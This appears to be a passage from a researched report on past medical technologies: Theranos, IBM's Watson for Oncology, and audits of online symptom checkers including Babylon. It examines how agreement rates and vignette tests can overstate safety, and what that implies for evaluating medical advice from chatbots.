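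Neither figure is a count of people harmed, because some voided results may have been correct and some results that Theranos let stand may have been wrong. There appears to be no public figure for how many customers changed their treatment because of a wrong result. Some individual cases came out in the criminal trials. One woman's Theranos test was positive for HIV, but two later tests showed that she did not have it. Another woman received incorrect results about her pregnancy.

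Theranos was slow to correct faulty results. CMS noted that the company dated its fix for a clotting test problem to September 25, 2015, but began issuing corrected reports on November 10, more than six weeks later. Doctors use this test to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Too much of the drug can cause bleeding and too little can allow a clot, and a patient could have taken the wrong dose throughout that time. Some of the Edison results were presumably about two years old when Das voided them. Voiding a result did not supply the correct value, so patients who still needed one had to give blood again.

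### Refunds, settlements and verdicts

In April 2017 Theranos settled with CMS and with Arizona. Under the CMS settlement, it agreed to stay out of blood testing for at least two years in return for lower penalties. It paid Arizona $4.65 million to refund every customer in full, whether or not the company had voided their results, plus $200,000 in civil penalties. The average refund was just under $61. Theranos denied breaking Arizona's consumer fraud law.

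Walgreens sued Theranos in 2016 and settled the following year. Customers sued both companies. Theranos dissolved in 2018, which left Walgreens, which had hosted the tests in its stores, as the defendant with money. In 2023 Walgreens agreed to pay $44 million to settle the customers' class action, more than nine times what Theranos had refunded in Arizona.

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of three counts of wire fraud against investors and one of conspiring to defraud them. It acquitted her on all four patient-related counts it considered. In a separate trial that July, a jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients. Holmes was sentenced to 11¼ years and Balwani to nearly 13, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both sentences in 2025. *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) gives the date of her move as August 2027.

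The acquittals mean prosecutors did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Holmes had schemed to defraud patients, not that the tests worked. The same jury heard extensive evidence that the Edison did not work. Holmes dealt with investors directly, in meetings and on a recorded call, whereas patients mostly knew the company through its advertising and their test results. The Ninth Circuit notes that the evidence tied Balwani to the inaccurate results and to the purchase of advertisements, which may help explain why the second jury decided differently.

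Criminal fraud cases are a poor way to compensate patients. The courts ordered Holmes and Balwani to pay $452 million in restitution, calculated from what investors had put in. Bloomberg Law's *Elizabeth Holmes’ Fraud Conviction Upheld by Ninth Circuit* (2025) reports that the money is owed to 14 victims. Arizona's refunds likewise returned what customers had paid for their tests. Repayment makes sense for investors, who lost money, but a patient who takes the wrong dose of a blood thinner has lost far more than the price of the test. Arizona's customers did get their money back without proving that anyone had intended to deceive them or that their own results were wrong, and Theranos agreed to the refunds almost five years before the Holmes verdict.

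### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Theranos depended on secrecy. Outsiders could not buy an Edison and test it, and even the Mount Sinai team, whose study had 60 volunteers, could not see which machine had produced a result. A public chatbot is much easier to examine. Anyone can give it a written case with a known answer, much as a lab runs a quality-control sample, and repeat the test the next day. Researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school tested ChatGPT Health this way with 60 vignettes. If a chatbot company overstated its product's accuracy, an outsider could disprove the claim within days.

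This openness is limited because outside testers see only the answers to their own questions, while the company holds users' conversations and any internal tests it has chosen not to publish. A company can also release a new version after a study ends. These are ordinary gaps in evidence, unlike forged endorsements or staged demonstrations, and it would be unfair to treat chatbot makers as suspects because Holmes lied.

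Two parts of the story apply to AI medical advice, and neither depends on fraud. The first is that Theranos could sell its tests before anyone outside the company had checked them. An honest company that overestimated its device could have done the same, and its customers would have found errors just as hard to notice.

Harm among Theranos's more than 175,000 customers came to light slowly. Customers could not tell a wrong result from a right one by looking at it, and one woman with a false HIV result discovered the error only because she took more tests. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly tells to stay at home may likewise recover anyway and remember the advice as good. If that person gets worse, the hospital may never hear about the chatbot. Exposing Theranos took a former employee's complaint, a newspaper, and inspectors with the power to demand records. The inspectors reported their findings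 more than two years after the first sale.

A chatbot company could find its errors harder to correct than Theranos did. A laboratory that discovers a bad batch of reagent can look up every patient whose blood it tested with that batch. A chatbot's errors may depend on how each person described the problem, so its maker would have to review the conversations one by one to find out whom to warn.

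## Watson for Oncology, 2012 to 2022

Unlike Theranos's customers, most people who received advice from Watson for Oncology were cancer doctors, who could compare it with their own judgement. In 2012 IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train the software. The Watson name was already famous because an earlier IBM system had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which republishes a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that IBM sold more of the oncology software in India and Southeast Asia than in the United States. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

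### How it ranked treatments

Hospital staff entered a patient's details, such as age, tumour type and stage, test results and earlier treatment. Watson then sorted treatments into three groups. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) defines these groups. "Recommended" treatments, in green, were those Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred. "For consideration" treatments, in orange, were alternatives with evidence behind them, and "not recommended" treatments, in red, might be unacceptable.

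Watson's ranking of treatments came entirely from the New York doctors who trained it. It also displayed journal articles about each treatment as background, which gave some hospital staff the impression that it based its advice on the world's medical literature. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, noticed that Watson sometimes suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported the suggestion with a study of patients whose cancer had.

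A STAT reporter watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers train Watson on bladder cancer. They had to decide what it should recommend when a tumour survived six rounds of chemotherapy, although there is little evidence for any option at that point. One of the oncologists, Marisa Kollmeier, said it was hard to know without evidence whether a treatment belonged in green, but the group still had to pick a colour.

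Many of the cases used to train Watson described invented patients. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that doctors and engineers made up these "synthetic" cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and that one or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it had started with real records in 2014, but that IBM found synthetic cases more suitable because old records do not always reflect the newest standards of care. That concern is reasonable, but invented patients have no outcomes, so Watson could learn only what a few doctors would prescribe, not which patients lived longer. In 2018 John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, still told an audience that Watson had ingested "all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and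 results".

### The agreement studies

Most research on Watson measured concordance, which is how often its advice matched the treatment doctors chose. The doctors were often a tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss each case together.

The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), compared Watson with the tumour board at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancers and reported 93% agreement. The team, which included IBM employees, counted a match if the board's choice was in Watson's green or orange group.

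The first comparison had produced a much lower figure. Coiera's *Journal Review* (2018), a critique of the full paper, points out that Watson and the board initially agreed in 73% of cases, and that the board's choice was in Watson's green group in only 46%. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson gave all its advice in 2016. Treatments had changed in the meantime, so the researchers sensibly asked the board to reconsider the cases where the two differed, without showing it Watson's answers. But the board did not reconsider the cases where it had agreed with Watson, and it might have changed its mind about some of those too, so the second round could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

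Coiera also notes that the study left out four rarer types of breast cancer that Watson was not trained for, and that two cancer doctors read the patients' records and entered the data by hand. Reading the records and entering the data may have been some of the hardest work.

Later studies varied widely. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 of them, including these:

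| Cancer | Country | Patients | Green or orange | Green only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | India | 638 | 93% | 62% |
| Breast | China | 1,301 | 69% | 25% |
| Colorectal | China | 250 | 91% | 81% |
| Colorectal | South Korea | 656 | 66% | 49% |
| Lung | China | 310 | 85% | 35% |
| Stomach | South Korea | 322 | 87% | 73% |
| Stomach | China | 235 | 55% | 43% |
| Cervical | China | 246 | 73% | 42% |
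| Prostate | South Korea | 201 | 74% | 53% |
| Thyroid | South Korea | 207 | 77% | 77% |

One Chinese study found 96% agreement with Watson for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer, but it included only 24 patients with ovarian cancer and 42 with stomach cancer. Oncologists at one Copenhagen hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine of the earlier studies. Agreement was 81.5% when both green and orange treatments counted as a match (1,807 patients), though the paper's own figures by cancer stage add up to 84%. It was 52.7% when only green counted (2,463 patients). Because the orange group makes such a difference, readers need to know how many treatments it held. A match would mean little if Watson listed ten options. Coiera could not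 find the number of orange treatments in the Manipal paper.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

A high agreement rate shows that the software's recommendations match the habits of a group of doctors. In the US study by McNamara and colleagues, one of the three breast cancer specialists had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. She chose Watson's green option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for her colleagues. The difference could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if Watson had learned that hospital's preferences along with its medical knowledge.

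The agreement rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. In one Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer (cancer that has spread to other organs), Watson and the doctors agreed on treatment for only 27.5% of patients. About 40% of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs that China had not yet approved. In South Korea, agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64% to 20% after the national insurer began paying for biologic drugs. Doctors started using them, while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy.

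Agreement between Watson and doctors does not establish clinical utility, meaning that patients do better. Two Chinese studies seem to come closer because they compared survival. In one, stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. In the other, a study of 175 colorectal cancer patients, those whose treatment did not match had 2.8 times the risk of death. But doctors often depart from standard treatment because a patient is too old or too ill to tolerate it, and such patients tend to die sooner whatever treatment they receive. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about the colorectal study, where patients with advanced cancer had both lower agreement and shorter survival. Researchers can adjust for cancer stage, but not for frailty that a doctor noticed but did not record.

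Even if Watson's recommendations always matched those of a hospital's specialists, a hospital with good specialists would have little reason to buy it, since it would be paying for advice it was going to follow anyway. A Dutch company that was helping IBM introduce Watson in the Netherlands told STAT it had no interest in concordance and wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking. For that purpose, the useful cases are the ones where Watson disagrees with the doctors and is right, but these count as errors in a concordance study.

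### How a high rate can hide dangerous advice

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally. Suppose a tumour board treats 1,000 patients, of whom 950 are routine and 50 have a complication that makes the standard drug dangerous. System A recommends the standard drug for every patient. System B detects the complications, but in 100 routine cases it recommends a different drug that works equally well.

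| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among 950 routine patients | 940 | 850 |
| Matches among 50 patients with the complication | 0 | 50 |
| Overall agreement | 94% | 90% |

System A has the higher agreement rate but could kill 50 people, so a hospital that chose between the two systems by agreement rate would buy the wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues describe a Chinese study of 149 lung cancer patients in which Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' in 65.8% of cases. The researchers calculated that the rate would have been 93.2% if Watson had offered two drugs that Chinese doctors use as substitutes for Western ones, so about four-fifths of the disagreements were probably harmless. Another disagreement lowered the rate by less than one percentage point but involved a patient who had active tuberculosis as well as cancer. Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and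 radiation, which could have let the tuberculosis spread and killed the patient quickly. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

A few difficult patients also tend to account for many of the disagreements. In the study by McNamara and colleagues, 7 of the 88 cases produced 59% of the specialists' disagreements with Watson. One was an 85-year-old woman whose cancer had reached five lymph nodes. Watson recommended hormone treatment, while all three specialists chose chemotherapy. The study does not establish who was right. To find out, researchers would need to examine each disagreement, preferably with reviewers who did not know which advice came from the software, and record how much harm the worse choice could do. The same caution applies to current chatbot tests in which physicians grade the answers.

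### What IBM knew

In June and July 2017 Andrew Norden, an oncologist and Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, gave two internal presentations on the product. STAT obtained parts of them and reported on them in July 2018. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

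Norden's slides were just as critical of the evidence. They described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and warned that a rigorous study could embarrass IBM and damage its business. Norden co-authored the Manipal paper, which appeared in print the following February. When STAT asked about the lack of clinical trials, he replied that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison is poor because almost everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, which makes its benefit obvious. A cancer patient without Watson still has an oncologist, so only a trial could show how much Watson adds.

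Nobody has publicly identified a patient whom Watson's advice harmed. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from a system test and did not concern a real patient. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) stated that no patients were harmed, but STAT had reported only that the documents did not mention any harm. Such harm would be difficult to detect because many people with advanced cancer die despite good treatment. A hospital would have to compare large groups of patients to notice that some had died sooner than they should have.

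### The separate project at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012 on its own Oncology Expert Advisor, at first for leukaemia. Accounts of Watson's failure often include the centre's $62 million loss on this project, which was a different product from Watson for Oncology. IBM told STAT that the work on the two was separate.

The University of Texas System, which runs MD Anderson, audited the project in autumn 2016 and published the results on January 31, 2017. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) puts the spending at $62.1 million and reports that the centre had skirted the university's purchasing rules. According to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, the auditors faulted the project's leader, Lynda Chin, for signing contracts without authority and paying invoices for services the centre had not received.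 They also noted that IBM had withdrawn its support in September 2016, and they said doctors should not use the system to treat patients.

Chin admitted signing one document by mistake but denied paying for undelivered work, and called the system a technical success. The audit's main findings concerned contracts and payments, so they are poor evidence of the quality of Watson's medical advice. Chin's account of the engineering is more relevant. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, with their abbreviations, errors and differing styles, and she said this was much harder than anyone had expected.

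### The defence, and the sale

IBM answered the 2018 report by pointing to 11 software updates in the previous year, some of which added national treatment guidelines, and to 230 hospitals using the product. Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors did not deny that Watson reflected their preferences. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias", arguing that long experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial.

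In a December 2016 company post, *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, IBM's deputy chief health officer reported an agreement rate of only 45% for metastatic breast cancer at Manipal, but argued that "Watson wasn't wrong" because doctors had often overridden sound advice to suit a patient's circumstances. One woman, for example, wanted to keep her hair for her daughter's wedding. That may well be true, but by the same reasoning, high agreement rates should not count as evidence for Watson.

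The best argument for Watson was that it could help hospitals with few or no specialists. S.P. Somashekhar, who led the Manipal study, said that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for. A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Copying a good New York hospital could have given those patients much better treatment than they would have received from a generalist.

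McNamara and colleagues tested part of this idea by showing breast cancer cases to ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers. These doctors chose a green or orange treatment 75.5% of the time without Watson and 95.3% of the time with it. Because the standard was Watson's own categories, the result mainly shows that the doctors took its advice, though the researchers called it an improvement. The advice was probably good in most cases, since breast cancer specialists working without Watson chose green or orange treatments 87.9% of the time.

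IBM appears to have wound the product down with little publicity. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed it Merative. Press reports put the price at more than $1 billion. IBM had paid $2.6 billion for Truven, one of the companies it bought to build the division. All 26 Watson studies that Wu and colleagues found were retrospective or observational, so none was a randomised trial.

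### Watson and today's chatbots

IBM sold Watson around the world before anyone had shown that it helped patients, but doctors could reject its advice, as they did for the man with tuberculosis. The Danish hospital rejected the whole product. This protection depended on how much the doctor knew. After seeing Watson's options, the breast cancer specialists in the US study changed 6.4% of their decisions, while the oncologists from other fields changed about 39%. In Mongolia, doctors rarely overruled it. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually knows less than any of these doctors, and would find it harder to recognise a dangerous answer.

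Chatbots learn differently, so they need not share Watson's particular faults. Watson learned about each cancer from a few hundred cases and one hospital's opinions, and it could rank only the treatments its trainers had given it. A chatbot learns from a great deal of text by many writers, and its developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, sometimes including doctors', so one hospital's habits are much less likely to dominate. Many chatbots can also look up a new guideline, whereas Watson's trainers had to add the literature and new cases themselves. Mark Kris, who led the training in New York, said the trainers had struggled to keep up when a conference presentation changed lung cancer treatment worldwide within a week.

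The broader training makes it harder to trace advice to its source. A doctor who knew how Watson worked could trace a green recommendation to Memorial Sloan Kettering and allow for that hospital's preferences. A chatbot's answer has no single origin, and it can change with the wording of the question. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with tumour boards. Agreement ranged from 16% to 93%, and several teams had to refine their prompts repeatedly to get advice that followed the guidelines. Most of the studies had 50 patients or fewer, and none tested a model newer than GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the chatbots of late 2026. The studies also relied on agreement with doctors, the same measure that had made Watson look better than it was.

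## Audits of online symptom checkers, 2015 to 2023

Online symptom checkers were easier to test than Watson, which researchers mostly judged by whether it agreed with doctors. Most checkers were free and public, so researchers could try vignettes on them without the maker's permission. By 2015 people were using these tools hundreds of millions of times a year, according to Harvard Gazette's *Self-diagnosis on Internet not always good practice* (2015), and medical schools, insurers and governments hosted some of them.

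### How symptom checkers work

The simplest symptom checkers follow a decision tree. The tool might ask someone with a headache whether it came on suddenly. Each answer determines which questions come next, until the tool gives advice. Some makers took their questions from protocols that nurses use on telephone advice lines.

Other tools calculate probabilities. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, by Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, describes the system built by Babylon, a London company. Medical experts drew up a network of diseases, symptoms and risk factors. The model estimates how common each disease is and how often it causes each symptom. As the user answers questions, the model updates the probability of each disease and asks the question that would best confirm or rule out the most likely ones. To choose its advice, it weighs the probability of each disease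 against the harm each recommendation would do, with a penalty for over-triage.

Suppose a user reports chest pain and nausea, and the only possible causes are a heart attack and a panic attack. Heart attacks produce these symptoms 60% of the time and panic attacks 20% of the time. Sending a heart attack patient home does 100 units of harm, and sending a panic attack patient to the emergency department does 5. If heart attacks account for 10% of cases of the two conditions among people like this user, the chance of a heart attack is (10% × 60%) ÷ (10% × 60% + 90% × 20%), or 25%.

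| | Heart attacks are 10% of the two conditions | Heart attacks are 1% of the two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a heart attack, given the symptoms | 25% | 3% |
| Expected harm of staying home | 25 | 2.9 |
| Expected harm of going to the emergency department | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Advice | Emergency department | Stay home |

Two people with identical symptoms can get opposite advice because they belong to groups with different rates of disease. Babylon's designers added fixed rules that require urgent advice for certain dangerous combinations of symptoms, whatever the likely cause.

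Both kinds of tool can suggest only the conditions on their list, whereas a chatbot has no such list.

### The 2015 audit

The first large audit, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, BMJ, July 2015), tested 23 free English-language tools on 45 vignettes, most of them from material used to teach medical students. Fifteen vignettes described conditions that needed emergency care, such as a blood clot in the lung, 15 described conditions that needed a doctor but not urgently, such as a middle-ear infection, and 15 described conditions that needed only self-care, such as a cold. Some tools gave only a diagnosis or only triage advice, and some could not handle every case, so the audit produced 770 diagnostic results and 532 triage results.

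The symptom checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and in their top 20 in 58%. Their triage advice was right in 57% of evaluations.

| Type of case | Correct triage advice |
|---|---|
| Emergency | 80% |
| Non-emergency | 55% |
| Self-care | 33% |

Individual tools' triage accuracy ranged from 33% to 78%. The tools that were best at diagnosis did not give the best triage advice. A tool can give the right triage advice without the right diagnosis, since a person with a fever, stiff neck and confusion needs to go to hospital whether the cause is meningitis or encephalitis.

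The overall triage score is a poor guide to safety. One tool, iTriage, always recommended emergency care, so it was right in every emergency, wrong in every other case, and scored 33%. A tool that always recommended staying home would have scored the same. When a tool suggested several places to seek care, the researchers counted the most urgent one, which also favoured caution in emergencies (I.M. Matters, *Online symptom checkers lacked diagnostic and triage accuracy in simulated cases*, 2015).

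The next year, the Harvard researchers gave the cases to 234 physicians, with at least 20 solving each one. Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine* reports that the physicians put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tools, and in their top three 84% of the time, compared with 51%. The gap was widest for severe and uncommon conditions. Razzaki and colleagues objected that the comparison did not properly test how doctors and software gather information, because the physicians read finished cases.

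### Later audits

Several teams repeated the exercise with other tools and cases. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies, including the first four in this table. The fifth row gives the median tool's score from *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022), which reused the 45 Harvard cases.

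| Audit | Tools | Vignettes | Correct diagnosis first | Triage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2015 | 23 | 45 | 34% | 57% |
| Australia, 2020 | 36 | 48 | 36% | 49% |
| Ada Health and others, 2020 | 8 | 200 | 26% | 90% |
| Britain, 2021 | 12 | 50 | 38% | 58% |
| Berlin, tested in 2020 | 22 | 45 | 46% | 56% |

The 90% stands out because that study used a looser standard, counting advice as safe even if it was one level less urgent than the correct answer. The seven family doctors in the study scored 97% by the same standard, and they put the correct diagnosis first 71% of the time.

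In the Australian audit, the tools gave correct triage advice in 63% of emergencies. The eight tools that described themselves as using AI put the right diagnosis first in 46% of cases, compared with 32% for the others. Nobody checked what the makers meant by AI, which could have been anything from machine learning to a set of simple rules.

A tool's score also depended heavily on the cases used to test it. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covers eight studies of WebMD's symptom checker. The checker's rate of correct first diagnoses ranged from 3% for a group of emergency patients with hepatitis C to 53% on the Australian vignettes.

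Schmieding and colleagues' audit is the best evidence on whether the tools improved, because it used the same cases as the 2015 audit. Diagnosis appeared to get better, with the median tool's score rising from 36% to 46%. But the cases had been public for five years, so developers could have trained their software on them. Overall triage accuracy hardly changed, at 59% in 2015 and 56% in 2020, but the kind of error did. These figures cover the tools that could recommend all three levels of care:

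| | 2015 (11 tools) | 2020 (17 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 79% | 57% |
| Emergencies told to see a doctor less urgently | 17% | 40% |
| Emergencies told to care for themselves | 4% | 3% |
| Non-emergencies sent to emergency care | 32% | 13% |
| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 18% | 3% |

The newer tools sent far fewer people to hospital unnecessarily, but they missed twice the share of emergencies. In most of the missed emergencies, the tool's advice was still to see a doctor. That is safer than advice to stay home, but someone with a clot in the lung could die before the appointment. The two samples contained mostly different tools, so the change does not mean that each maker made its product less cautious.

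Which set of tools was better depends on who uses them. A third of the audit's cases were emergencies, which is probably much higher than the share among people looking up symptoms at home. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 50 have an emergency, 450 need a doctor less urgently and 500 need only self-care. At the audits' error rates, the results would be:

| | 2015 tools | 2020 tools |
|---|---|---|
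| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 40 | 29 |
| Emergencies missed | 10 | 21 |
| Other users sent to emergency care | 235 | 73 |

The newer tools would avoid about 15 unnecessary emergency visits for each additional emergency they missed. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues note that there is no agreed acceptable rate for either error. Without one, a maker can present a cautious tool as safe or a less cautious one as efficient, and no one can tell from the audits which is preferable.

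Schmieding and colleagues also compared the 22 symptom checkers with laypeople who had judged the same cases unaided. The median layperson recognised 73% of the emergencies and correctly ruled out an emergency in 90% of the other cases. Only 4 of the tools did better on both measures. Five did better at deciding whether a case needed any medical care, but none beat the laypeople at both this decision and identifying emergencies.

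### What written cases leave out

Researchers or their assistants typed in the cases and could copy the facts from the page, whereas patients must choose which facts to enter. Schmieding and colleagues cite an experiment in which laypeople entered information into symptom checkers inconsistently, and warn that audits may therefore overestimate the tools' accuracy in ordinary use. Later trials of chatbots with members of the public tested this directly.

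The Harvard cases also contain information that few patients would have. One, about a man with a painful, swollen eye, includes the results of a doctor's examination. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) built a more realistic set of cases from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms to doctors. They chose 45 posts to match the mix of complaints people enter into symptom checkers, and changed little beyond spelling and units. Two physicians then agreed on the right level of care for each.

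Laypeople, symptom checkers and language models were all more accurate on patients' own descriptions, taken from Reddit, than on the clinicians' cases, with odds of a correct answer about 1.5 to 2 times as high. They also gave safer advice on the Reddit cases, and their errors leaned more towards over-triage. The clinicians' cases may have been harder. The team had also excluded posts that gave too little detail, so the test left out the people who describe their symptoms worst. The tools ranked differently on the two sets of cases, which is a serious problem for anyone using an audit to choose between them.

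In some cases the answer key is open to dispute. Two conditions can look the same on the first day, and a doctor might need a scan or a blood test to tell them apart. The right level of care can also differ between countries, depending on how quickly people can see a family doctor.

Many of the studies came from the makers. Ada Health, a German company, led the 2020 comparison of eight apps, and its own app came first with 48% of diagnoses correct. Ada also came first, with 72%, in the British audit, which was independent of the company, and this makes the 2020 result less suspect. Still, a maker that chooses the cases can make its product look better without falsifying anything. Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, tested a Swedish company's tool on cases that telephone staff had triaged wrongly.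 Such cases are usefully difficult, but even a perfect score would not show that the tool was better than the telephone line, because the sample left out the calls that staff had handled correctly.

### Tests with real patients

Half of the studies in Riboli-Sasco and colleagues' review used real patients or their records, and their results varied even more than those from vignettes. One tool matched the triage nurse's decision for 27% of 429 patients at a Canadian emergency department, and another for 31% of 25,333 patients in Britain. A Dutch app matched a nurse's decision for 81% of 126 users. Part of the difference comes from the scales, because an exact match is less likely when emergency nurses choose among five levels of urgency, as they often do. In Hong Kong, two tools under-triaged 24% and 45% of the emergency cases that researchers entered from patients' charts.

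The most detailed test of a symptom checker used by patients themselves took place at an emergency department in Rhode Island. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, Fraser describes how 40 patients used Ada's app before seeing a doctor. Three other emergency physicians then diagnosed the patients from what they had entered. Ada's list included at least one of the hospital's final diagnoses for 70% of the 30 patients in that analysis, compared with 69% for the physicians' lists. Ada had an advantage because it could list five conditions, while the physicians could list only three. The physicians also did not see the patients, so the result does not mean that Ada was as good as an emergency doctor at the bedside.

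At least two of the three physicians judged Ada's triage advice too risky for 5 of 37 patients, or 14%. All three agreed on only two of those five. The study excluded critically ill patients and missed people who had wrongly stayed home instead of going to the hospital, although a symptom checker could help or harm these two groups the most.

### Babylon

On June 27, 2018, at an event at the Royal College of Physicians in London, Babylon, which offered a symptom checker, announced that its AI could diagnose common diseases as well as human doctors. The company had already reported in-house results in which its software beat doctors and nurses on 102 vignettes. IE University's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* gives the software's accuracy as 90.2%, compared with about 75% for the clinicians.

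The claim rested partly on Babylon's score of 81%, reported by Telecare Aware, on questions like those in the exam for British family doctors. The main evidence was the study by Razzaki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Babylon. Outside practitioners wrote 100 vignettes. Family doctors then played the patients in mock consultations with Babylon's software and with seven other doctors, each of whom saw between 47 and 78 of the vignettes.

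| | Babylon | Average of seven doctors | Range among doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| List included the correct condition | 80.0% | 83.9% | 64.1% to 93.8% |
| Share of listed conditions that were correct | 44.4% | 43.6% | 33.9% to 56.5% |
| Triage was safe | 97.0% | 93.1% | 88.2% to 100% |
| Triage was safe and not overcautious | 90.0% | 90.5% | 85.7% to 94.1% |

The mock consultations improved on earlier audits because both the software and the doctors had to ask for information. But the design helped Babylon in several ways. Every case involved a condition that its software covered, which excluded skin problems, pregnancy and children's illnesses. The doctors had to choose their diagnoses from the software's list so that the judge could not tell which answers were human. Some of the people playing patients were doctors who worked for Babylon and could describe symptoms more clearly than most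 patients.

The test had too few cases to show that Babylon equaled the doctors. With 100 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Six of the seven doctors listed the correct condition more often than Babylon did, and one doctor's score of 64.1% pulled down the average, which would otherwise have been 87%. Three doctors separately rated the quality of the lists. Two found Babylon's comparable to the doctors', but the third, who worked for Babylon, rated 52% of its lists acceptable, compared with at least 77% for every human.

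In a November 2018 letter to The Lancet, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong argued against Babylon's claim. They praised the company for publishing a fairly detailed description of its system, Management in Practice reports. But they found no convincing evidence that it "can perform better than doctors in any realistic situation" and thought it might do significantly worse. Babylon replied that its study was preliminary and that some of the press had misinterpreted the claim. Babylon's paper had called for larger studies with real patients. Megan Mahoney, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, told Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* that it was "great for an internal validation study" but that she would not put the software into a medical practice on that evidence.

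Forsdick (2018), in *Could an app replace your GP?*, reported that Babylon had 1.4 million British users, including the health secretary, Matt Hancock. In 2019 the company ran the fifth-largest family practice in England's National Health Service (NHS) and was worth more than $2 billion, but it had not yet tested its symptom checker in a randomised trial.

Doctors began to publish examples of dangerous advice. In September 2019 an NHS consultant who posted as "Dr Murphy" entered the case of a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea into Babylon's symptom checker. It suggested depression or a panic attack when the patient was a woman. When the patient was a man, it also suggested serious heart problems and advised going to the emergency room or calling an ambulance. The software could produce this difference if it used a lower starting probability of heart disease for women. Babylon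 acknowledged that bias in health care was a problem but defended its software. Examples chosen by one critic can reveal a fault, but they can't be used to estimate how often the software is wrong.

Regulators placed few requirements on symptom checkers at the time. The FDA chose not to enforce its device rules against tools like Babylon's, which it considered relatively low-risk. In Britain, makers generally registered them with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) as Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, for which makers themselves declare that their products meet the rules. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, a study of how such tools handle heart attacks, found that at least five of the seven that gave triage advice were Class I devices. All the tools it tested carried disclaimers saying they did not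 provide medical diagnosis or advice.

Babylon listed its shares in New York in 2021 and collapsed in August 2023. Its US businesses filed for bankruptcy, its British company went into administration, and another health company, eMed, bought the British operations. Babylon failed because it ran out of money, so its collapse is weak evidence about the accuracy of its symptom checker. By then Babylon also employed doctors and ran clinics, and much of its spending was unrelated to the software.

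### Compared with telephone lines and search engines

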